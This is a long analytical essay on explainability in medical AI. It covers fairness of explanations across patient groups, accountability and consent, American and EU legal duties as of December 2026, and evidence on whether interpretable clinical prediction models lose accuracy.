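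Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including patients' self-reported race in imaging datasets where possible. Many public datasets still lack it. Of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only two record race, so nobody can use the other four to audit a model by race.

### Explanations that work better for some groups

Explanations that hospitals use to look for unfairness should be equally faithful for everyone. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the fidelity of four post hoc explanation methods between groups on four datasets. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Only one dataset was medical. It covered deaths in intensive care, and the groups compared were men and women. The largest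 gaps may have come from the other three datasets, which concerned income, law exams and reoffending.

They also proved that unequal fidelity can mislead someone who judges a model's fairness from its explanation. Let B(x) be 1 if the opaque model flags patient x and 0 if it does not, and let E(x) be the output of the simpler model that explains it. The gap is the share of group 1 that a model flags minus the share of group 0. Then:

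gap(E) − gap(B) = mean of (E − B) in group 1 − mean of (E − B) in group 0

Suppose an opaque model flags 30% of men and 30% of women, but the explanation flags 30% of men and 24% of women. The explanation shows a six-point gap that the model does not have. An explanation can also hide a real gap. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which SHAP made characteristics such as race look unimportant although the model relied on them. According to *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), differences in explanation quality between groups are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, which is also when people most need an explanation.

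Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, compared patients by breast density. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. In 1,345 images of breasts with cancer, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. About half of this gap came from differences between the cases, chiefly because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which the maps located less well. The remaining gap of 7.6 points was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, so a map that missed the cancer may have correctly shown that the classifier relied on other parts of the image.

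Equally good explanations would not guarantee equally good predictions. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) studied a model that screens for diabetic eye disease. The model's performance differed between ethnic groups, but its heat maps stayed fairly consistent across them, and the study found no significant link between the differences in performance and the consistency of the maps. Comparing the maps would therefore not have alerted a doctor to the gap in performance.

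### Whether a fair procedure requires an explanation

Equal error rates may not satisfy a patient refused a liver transplant. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) make this point central to *"Just" accuracy?*, their reply to London, who ranks accuracy above explainability. They agree that accuracy is vital for fair results, because it directs scarce organs to the people who will benefit most. But they argue that a fair procedure also requires explanation, especially when a refusal can mean death. They draw on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who holds that fair rationing of care needs public reasons and a way to revise decisions.

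Most countries give livers first to the patients most likely to die on the waiting list, using a score based on three blood measurements. The United Kingdom uses a formula with 28 variables describing the donor and the recipient, which is harder to follow, but an expert can still see how much each variable counts. Researchers have also built neural networks to predict how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient. They expect these to be more accurate, but the networks do not show the weight of each variable. Even if the developers exclude a patient's occupation, address and ethnicity, a combination of clinical variables may stand in for them. Rueda and colleagues argue that with such networks nobody can check whether irrelevant facts determined who got the liver, and that it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible.

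Hidden stand-ins can bias readable models as well as opaque ones. The cost algorithm would have been just as biased with a readable formula, and the researchers needed patients' health records to detect the bias. This part of the argument therefore supports audits with good data more than it supports explanation. The remaining argument for explanation is that patients have a claim to know the reasons for a decision.

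A hospital could reply that independent audits and a right of appeal are enough. Rueda and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow opaque algorithms in some circumstances, if people make the final decision and the hospital explains why it uses the software and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. They are also less worried when there is enough for every patient, as with three livers for three patients. They cite a study in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to choose accuracy when they had to pick one in allocating scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though they preferred explainability in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues rightly add that a vote cannot settle an ethical question.

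Audits and appeals themselves require considerable openness. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, recommend audits by outside experts and describe proposals for hospital departments that monitor algorithms. Both the auditors and the departments would need access to outputs and patient data. Patients can appeal against a decision only if they know about it, and many of those whom the cost algorithm passed over had probably never heard of the programme. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses this case and others to argue for clearer responsibilities, including ways to inform patients and offer them redress.

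An appeal against an opaque model's decision can succeed without an explanation, depending on what the patient disputes. If a blood result was wrong, the hospital can correct it and run the model again. If patients suspect bias against their ethnic group, an audit can test for it. If they object to the model's aim, such as giving each liver to the person in whom it will last longest, the hospital has to publish that aim but not the model's formula.

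The difficult case is a patient who believes the score is wrong about them in particular. With an additive score, an appeal panel can see which characteristics lowered the patient's place on the list and ask whether they should count. With a neural network, the panel can change the inputs and see how the output changes, or ask other doctors to reassess the patient, but it may never learn why the score was low. This is a good reason to prefer a readable score when hospitals ration life-saving care, but not a decisive one. As Rueda and colleagues acknowledge, a less accurate score would also wrong some patients, because livers would go to the wrong people.

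## Accountability, consent and the legal duty to explain

A patient who loses a place on a transplant list may want someone held accountable. This can require a clinician to justify the decision, or a manufacturer or hospital to pay compensation if its software caused harm. Patients also need to understand enough to accept or refuse treatment. Justification, compensation and consent each require different information from different people, and much of that information is not about how the model works internally.

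### Justifying a clinical decision

Doctors have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and sometimes to a disciplinary board. A doctor who followed a model's advice needs a reason to think it was likely to be right for that patient. So even if the model's answer comes with an explanation, the developer has to tell the doctor what the model is for, which patients it was tested on and how often it was wrong, and the hospital has to add how well it has worked locally.

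A good track record can justify deferring to an opaque model. Suppose a model is right about whether patients have a certain disease 85% of the time, a doctor is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 400 patients, they would disagree on about 130, and the model would be right in about 85 of those cases. The doctor could use these figures to defend always deferring to the model, but that policy would be wrong in about a third of the disagreements, and the doctor could not tell which ones.

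These figures are also averages, and the doctor may have information that the model lacks, for example that a drug has distorted a patient's blood test. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it used that test. An additive model would also show how much the test changed the result. With an opaque model, the doctor could, if the software allows it, enter a normal value and see whether the advice changes.

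Some philosophers worry that no one deserves blame when a machine-learning system makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. In medicine the gap is smaller than the term suggests, because people choose to build, buy and follow a model, and can be careless at each stage. A hospital that adopts a sepsis model without testing it is at fault even if no one could have predicted which patients it would miss.

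A greater danger is that the blame falls on the wrong person. Hospitals often leave the final decision to a clinician, which suggests that the clinician will catch the model's errors. But in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased advice made clinicians much less accurate, and heat maps did not clearly help. It would be unfair to blame an individual doctor for missing errors that most doctors miss. The maker and the hospital can look for patterns across thousands of cases, so they should carry more of the responsibility for finding these errors.

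### Holding makers and hospitals liable

In a negligence claim, an injured patient generally must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the main question is whether the product was defective, and in some legal systems a maker can be liable without having been careless. In both kinds of claim, the hospital and the maker must disclose evidence to the patient's lawyers and the court.

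If a hospital had used the Pittsburgh pneumonia model with its asthma rule, and a patient with asthma had died after being sent home, the family's lawyers would need to know which version of the model the hospital used, what data it received, what risk it predicted and what the doctor did with the prediction. They would also want the maker's test results and a description of the training data. Every patient in that data had been in hospital, which would be strong evidence that the model was unfit for deciding whom to send home.

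An expert witness could show the effect of a patient's asthma by running the model once with it and once without. This would also work for a neural network, although reading the asthma term in an additive model would be quicker. But nobody could repeat the calculation if the hospital had not kept the inputs and the maker had since replaced the model. For liability, good records may therefore matter more than a readable model. A saved explanation could show what the doctor saw at the time, which bears on whether the doctor acted reasonably. It would be poor evidence of how the model worked unless it had high fidelity.

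Opacity hurts a patient's claim most when the patient must prove exactly what went wrong inside the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, eases this burden. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the maker fails to do so. It can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be true. The maker can rebut these presumptions. The directive makes it riskier to sell an opaque model without good evidence that it works, though it does not require models to be interpretable.

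### Consent and shared decisions

The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch made an influential argument against opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They expect AI to become more reliable than doctors, who would then have a professional duty to follow its advice unless they had good reason not to. In patient-centred medicine, doctors and patients are supposed to share information, weigh the options together and reach a common understanding, but a doctor cannot tell a patient why an opaque AI gave its advice. Doctors who followed the most reliable advice would therefore have to give up part of this ideal.

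One could reply that ordinary consent requires less explanation. Doctors seldom tell patients how a drug works, and patients can still agree to take it if they know what it is for, how often it helps and what harm it may do. Bjerring and Busch could answer that a doctor can usually say why this patient needs the drug, even if nobody fully understands its mechanism. An opaque AI recommendation may not give the doctor that reason.

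An AI's reasoning matters more when nothing else can confirm its output, as with a prediction that a cancer will return within five years. If a network flags a lump on a scan and a biopsy then shows cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy, and the network's reasoning hardly matters.

The argument is strongest when the AI recommends a treatment, because a recommendation includes a judgement about which outcomes matter most. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients survive for five years after an operation that often leaves them unable to speak, while 62 survive after radiotherapy, which usually preserves speech. A model that ranks treatments by survival will always recommend the operation, but some patients would accept a higher risk of death to keep their voice. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in 2019 about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked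 cancer treatments.

The developer can solve this problem by disclosing which outcome the model is designed to maximise, or by building a model that estimates the results of each treatment so that the patient can choose. The doctor could then discuss the survival figures of 70 and 62, and the effects on speech, without knowing how the model produced its estimates. Bjerring and Busch's argument is therefore much weaker against an opaque model that predicts outcomes than against one that only recommends a treatment.

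Patients often ask why their predicted chances of a good outcome are lower than average. The cause might be a mistake in their records, which they could correct, or a habit they could change. An interpretable model or a faithful explanation would help them find the mistake. It would be less reliable as advice about habits, because these models learn associations, and changing a habit may not change a patient's actual chances.

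To obtain consent, the doctor has to tell the patient about the options, the likely results of each and how uncertain the estimates are. The doctor can do this only if the developer has disclosed what the model predicts and how well it performs for similar patients.

### Telling patients that AI took part

Patients may also want to know whether AI was involved at all. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), published in the Michigan Law Review, proposes a rule about this. It opens with a doctor telling a patient that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later, the patient learns that an algorithm, which the doctor never mentioned, had ruled out cancer.

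The proposal builds on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American ruling that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant in deciding about treatment. Rodriguez argues that AI's part in a diagnosis meets this standard because courts already treat the identity and role of the person making a medical judgement as relevant to consent. They have done so in cases where one surgeon replaced another, a trainee took part, or a hospital sent a scan elsewhere for reading.

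Under the proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, patients would learn when AI had become a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision rather than just a background tool. It would not require a technical explanation, give patients a veto over AI or guarantee them care without it. Rodriguez suggests implementing the rule through professional guidance, hospital policies, product labels and the decision aids hospitals give patients.

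Better test results could not satisfy this demand for transparency, because it rests on a patient's right to know who or what exercised authority over their care. The demand is easy to meet even with an opaque model, but the notice alone would give patients little to act on. A patient who hears that a trainee will operate can ask about the trainee's experience. The natural equivalent for AI is to ask how often it is wrong, so the notice would be more useful if it included the AI's error rate.

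The boundary would also be hard to draw. Software that only decides which scan a radiologist reads first does not make a diagnosis but can delay one, and Rodriguez counts such sorting among the ways AI guides radiologists' attention. If hospitals used AI on nearly every scan, the notice could become one more form that patients sign without reading. The legal argument is also weaker in the many American states that judge disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients, because doctors could defend their silence by showing it was normal practice.

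### Public reason and the regulator

Another argument for explainable AI comes from political philosophy. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its use rests on public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could all reasonably accept. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that AI nobody can explain cannot meet this standard, and that only sufficiently explainable AI should be allowed.

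*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Ethical Theory and Moral Practice, argues that public reason does not require all medical AI to be explainable. Its definition of explainability is generous, since a developer need only identify the inputs most likely to have produced a result and give a plausible account of why they mattered. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP could meet this definition. The article still defends opaque tools, at least those that pose lower risks, if they pass rigorous performance tests and a public agency reviews them.

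It considers two ways to read Maclure's demand. If justice requires every decision to rest on knowledge of how the AI works, the demand faces the same difficulties as other calls for explainability. Supporters have not settled, for example, whether most doctors must actually understand the system or whether it is enough that a doctor could in principle. But if justice requires only public reasons for allowing the AI into an area of medicine, an agency can give those reasons without explaining the model.

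The article is most convincing on the second reading. Suppose a regulator approves a screening network because it found more cancers than radiologists did in a large trial, with no more false alarms. People of any religion or political outlook can assess that reason without knowing how the network works. The article also points out that researchers found the bias in the cost algorithm, which the article classes as non-explainable, and that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with bias.

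However, a public reason for a policy may not satisfy someone whom the policy harms. The regulator can tell a patient who was denied a liver why the country uses a certain model, but not why the model gave that patient a low score. The demand for "rigorous" testing is about as vague as the demand for explainability. The defence also works only if a competent regulator has actually tested the product, and United States law lets some decision-support software reach clinicians without such a review.

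### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main American and European rules that follow says that a medical model must be readable. Most ask for system documentation.

| Rule | Status | Who informs whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | In force | Maker informs clinician | Documentation and information about the individual case |
| US rule on predictive tools in health records | Repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026 | Software developer informs users | Documentation |
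| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Binds medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Maker informs hospital or clinician | Documentation, and outputs that users can interpret |
| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | Rules for the listed systems apply from 2 December 2027 | Organisation using the AI informs the affected person | Explanation of the AI's role and of the decision |
| EU data protection law | In force | Organisation making an automated decision informs the affected person | Explanation of how it used the person's data |

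#### The American exemption for decision software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), appeared on 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding. It explains how the agency reads the law's four conditions for exemption:

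- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and test results, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

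FDA's guidance on the last condition calls mostly for documentation, although the condition sounds like a requirement for an interpretable model. It recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies. FDA lists machine learning among the possible methods and wants this information however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary.

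Under the guidance, clinicians should also get information about the individual case, such as whether an expected test result is missing. According to the guidance, clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. This favours interpretable models, but a maker can use another approach as long as the clinician can still review the basis of the advice.

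As a result, the type of data and the urgency of the decision can matter more than whether anyone can understand how the model works. A simple formula that analyses a heart tracing is a device, while an opaque model that uses ordinary health records could in principle be exempt. In one of the guidance's examples, software predicts the risk of future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but would if it predicted problems in the next 24 hours.

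A clinician who has to act quickly probably has no time to review the basis of the advice, and is more prone to automation bias. A hospital sepsis alert therefore seems to be a device, even if its formula is readable. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its objection to urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still has not said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

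The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians will not rely too much on advice if they can review its basis. The evidence for this is weak, since radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues were no better at rejecting GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they could read its reasoning.

Software that fails any of the conditions remains a device, and so does software that advises patients or their carers directly. The FDA may then review evidence of its safety and effectiveness, but this does not mean the model has to be readable. Rodriguez notes that most of the AI devices the agency has cleared are for radiology, where opaque networks are common.

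#### The repeal of the American model cards

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets standards for health-record software and certifies products that meet them. Hospitals need certified products to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, a set often called a model card. These include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the information must be in plain language and accessible from within the software.

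The rule never required explanations of individual predictions. It also did not require the cards to be published, so patients and outside researchers could not count on seeing them. But it covered much of the information that hospitals lacked about the first Epic sepsis model.

ONC is now abolishing the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reported that the agency had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and had justified dropping the cards partly by saying that their clinical utility had not been demonstrated. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that it removes only 14 criteria but still drops the cards. The repeal also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these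 tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements still formally apply in early December.

Nonalgorithmic lists the agency's reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety.

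The commenters have the better argument, because although few clinicians would read about training data in the middle of a shift, a hospital committee can read about it before buying the tool and compare the promised performance with the results on its own wards. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get it that way, but a small hospital with one possible supplier has less power to insist. Many tools inside health records fall outside FDA device review. For those, the remaining federal safeguard is the discrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools but does not require makers to publish a model card.

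#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, high-risk systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III must comply with these duties from 2 December 2027, and those in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

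The date for medical devices is 2 August 2028, because Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a commentary for life sciences companies, gives the same deadline. An emergency triage system could be both a medical device and an Annex III system, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

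In the 2024 text, Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for specific groups of patients and relevant facts about the training data. These instructions document the system and go to the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, not to the patient.

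Besides documentation, Article 13 requires makers to design the system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article does not mention readable models, and it requires information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". A maker could plausibly comply with an opaque model by supplying well-calibrated risks, clear guidance on what they mean and a warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data, but the design requirement could also be read as a ban on opaque models. Nobody can yet be sure, because the technical standards that would show makers how to comply are late. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one finished standard for the Act, on quality management.

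Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require an account of the model's inner workings. A hospital might be able to comply by explaining which score it used, what the score measures, what cut-off it set and what else its staff considered.

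Many patients who expect a right to an explanation under Article 86 will not have it, because the right covers only systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems for emergency triage, and systems that set prices for health insurance. A public body's model for allocating livers might qualify. But a network that reads X-rays is normally high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient whose cancer it missed could not rely on Article 86. The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027, so patients probably cannot count on the right before then.

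#### Automated decisions under data protection law

A different right to an explanation already exists under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. When an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

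An organisation can provide that kind of explanation for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running it again, while a readable formula might fail the test if the person could not understand it. The main limit in medicine is that the decision must be based "solely" on automated processing. In an earlier credit case, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and the same reasoning might cover a hospital that routinely follows a model's score. It probably would not cover a doctor who considers the score alongside other evidence and reaches an independent judgement.

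## The accuracy cost on patient records

A hospital that chooses an interpretable model so that it can answer to patients and courts may get worse predictions. The accuracy cost is the predictive performance lost by using an interpretable model instead of the best opaque one. Many people assume that this loss always occurs. The evidence is best for patient records, which fit into a table with one row per patient and one column per characteristic. Researchers can train both kinds of model on the same table and compare them on patients left out of the training data.

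### Two kinds of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the trade-off formally without having to define interpretability. They suppose that someone has already sorted all the models a program could choose into readable and unreadable ones. Let H be the whole collection, H_I the readable part, and R(h) the share of new patients that model h gets wrong. Then:

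min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The best model in the whole collection cannot be worse than the best readable one, because the readable one belongs to the collection too. This much of the trade-off claim is certain. But a developer has only a limited number of past patients to choose with, and will usually end up with a model that is not the best in the collection. The error of the chosen model therefore has two parts:

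- **Approximation error** is the error that even the best model of the permitted kind would make.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error that arises because the developer chose from limited data. A very flexible model can fit accidents of the training sample, which do not recur in new patients.

Restricting the choice to readable models can raise but never lower the error of the best available model, but it often reduces the extra error that comes from choosing a model using limited data. In an invented example, the best opaque model has an error of 10% and the best readable one 11%.

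| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 11% |
| Estimation error with 1,000 training patients | 3% | 1% |
| Total with 1,000 training patients | 13% | 12% |
| Estimation error with 100,000 training patients | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Total with 100,000 training patients | 10.3% | 11.1% |

The readable model is more accurate in the small hospital but less accurate in the large one. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the kind of model, and a result from a few hundred patients may not hold for a national database.

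Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that, for some problems, a computer can quickly find a long formula that fits the data but cannot find a short one in any reasonable time, even if one exists. A developer may then see a loss of accuracy that comes from the difficulty of the search rather than from readability itself.

### The argument from many good models

Cynthia Rudin and colleagues have spent years on a more ambitious claim, that an accurate, readable model exists for most noisy tables of data. Their argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

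Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one:

Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + θ}

F is the family of models, L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 20% of patients wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 21% belongs to the set. Their main argument then runs as follows:

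1. Take a complex family of models and a simpler family inside it. One of their examples is formulas with any weights at all and, inside that family, point scores with a few whole-number weights.
2. Assume that every model in the complex family's Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, which gives nearly the same outputs.
3. Assume that the measure of error is smooth, so that models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same error.
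4. Imagine filling the Rashomon set with balls that do not overlap, each big enough to be sure of containing a simple model. The set must then contain at least as many simple models as balls, so a larger set guarantees more of them.

The proof is sound, but it depends mainly on the second assumption. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then so does the best one, and smoothness makes that simple model almost as accurate. The size of the set mainly affects how many such simple models there are and how easy they are to find. Without this assumption, a large set is not enough, because millions of slightly different neural networks may predict equally well even though no point score closely approximates any of them.

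Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large, and a readable model is worth looking for.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lending. The credit-scoring company FICO released a dataset for a competition to explain black boxes. On this dataset, an interpretable additive model reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.801 for logistic regression, 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. A single decision tree with seven end points classified about 72% of borrowers correctly, the same as the boosted trees and the network. The competition's organisers had thought that no model could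 be both interpretable and accurate on this dataset.

### Why noise matters

A table of patient records is noisy when the recorded facts do not determine the outcome, so one patient may die while another with an identical record survives. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that simple models are competitive because of noise. The steps of their argument have different kinds of support.

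| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's errors more variable | Proof for several kinds of random error in the labels |
| More variable errors widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data | Proof that the upper limit on this gap rises, though the gap itself need not |
| Analysts notice the gap and switch to simpler models | Experiments in which the standard checks chose smaller decision trees as noise increased |
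| In simpler families, a larger share of models is close to the best | Proof for decision trees under certain assumptions, and calculations on 19 datasets |

The last step compares simple models only with the best model in their own family, so it cannot show that they match an opaque one. The analyst makes that comparison in the third step, and finds that the simpler family does at least as well on data held back from training. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

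Suppose one model misclassifies 5% of patients and another 10%, and a clerk then records the wrong outcome for a random fifth of the patients. The measured error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. Noise of this kind makes the better model's advantage smaller and harder to detect, but does not remove it.

The argument weakens when the outcome is nearly certain from the data. Two yes-or-no models that are each wrong about 1% of patients can disagree on up to 2%, while two that are each wrong about 30% can disagree on up to 60%. With little noise, all the near-best models must behave almost identically, and if that behaviour is complicated, there may be no readable model that reproduces it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts this limit and gives image recognition as the main example, since a picture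 of a chair always shows a chair.

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma." Rudin argues that this conflict does not generally occur alongside a large Rashomon effect, and that Breiman saw it partly because the simple models of the time were too simple. For example, Rudin knows of no health model in which a straight-line effect of age would be right. Older tree-building programs chose one split at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes, which also partly answers the worry about search.

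This is a fair criticism of many comparisons, because an opaque model that beats logistic regression may not beat a more accurate readable model. But Rudin also writes that complex neural networks cannot make noticeable progress on noisy problems. That is a much stronger claim, and only results on real data can test it.

### Pneumonia and readmission, 2015

In their 2015 study of the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues also compared the two additive models with logistic regression and two opaque methods. They tested all five on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The data covered 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing, with nearly 4,000 characteristics for each.

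| Model | Readable? | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these figures, the best readable model lost no accuracy on pneumonia and almost none on readmission. The choice of readable model mattered, though. A hospital that used logistic regression to predict readmission would have lost 0.03, and might have blamed readability for the loss.

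Part of the additive model's advantage on pneumonia came from fitting curves to exact values. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The table does not include neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. The study did not test modern networks, so it is good evidence about the tree-based methods of 2015 but weak evidence about today's best opaque models.

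### When a gap is more than chance

The AUC of a model would differ slightly on another set of test patients, and the standard formula of Hanley and McNeil estimates by how much. The table applies the formula to models with an AUC of about 0.80 and an outcome that affects one patient in ten. Two models tested on the same patients tend to make errors on the same cases, so a smaller gap between them can be meaningful than if they were tested on different patients. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the errors in their AUCs.

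| Patients tested | Patients with the outcome | Margin of error for one AUC | Smallest gap between two models that is unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | ±0.053 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±0.017 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | ±0.005 | 0.002 |

If the correlation were 0.8, the gaps in the last column would have to be about 40% larger. Precision depends mostly on the number of patients with the outcome, so a large test of a rare event can still be imprecise.

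For the pneumonia test, with 451 deaths among 4,352 patients, the same calculation gives about 0.010 as the smallest gap that is unlikely to be chance. The additive model's lead of 0.014 over logistic regression is therefore probably real, but its lead of 0.008 over boosted trees could be chance. For the readmission test, the minimum is about 0.003. The two best models are tied, and both lead logistic regression by about ten times that minimum.

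The formula treats each model as fixed, so it omits the variation that comes from training on different patients. In the FICO comparison, Rudin and colleagues repeated the test on ten portions of the data, and each model's AUC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between portions. All the models except the random forest, which did worse, were within 0.02 of each other. The variation between portions overstates the uncertainty about which model is better, because some portions are harder for every model. Still, a lead of 0.01 in a single small study is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

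### Reviews of clinical prediction models

The largest body of evidence compares logistic regression with machine learning in general. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, which found that machine learning did not improve AUC.

They attribute this to the data hospitals have. Clinical tables are often small and noisy, with a few well-chosen characteristics that have roughly linear effects. Flexible methods need far more data than that. In one study, a random forest needed more than 20 times as many patients with the outcome per characteristic as logistic regression did to perform stably.

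The 2019 result is only roughly a comparison of readable and opaque models. The definition of machine learning that Hu and colleagues take from it includes versions of logistic regression in which a program selects the characteristics, and those versions can be readable. An average over many methods can also hide one that usually performs better. More than half of the studies did not clearly report how the researchers had tuned their models, so some of the opaque models may have been less accurate than they could have been.

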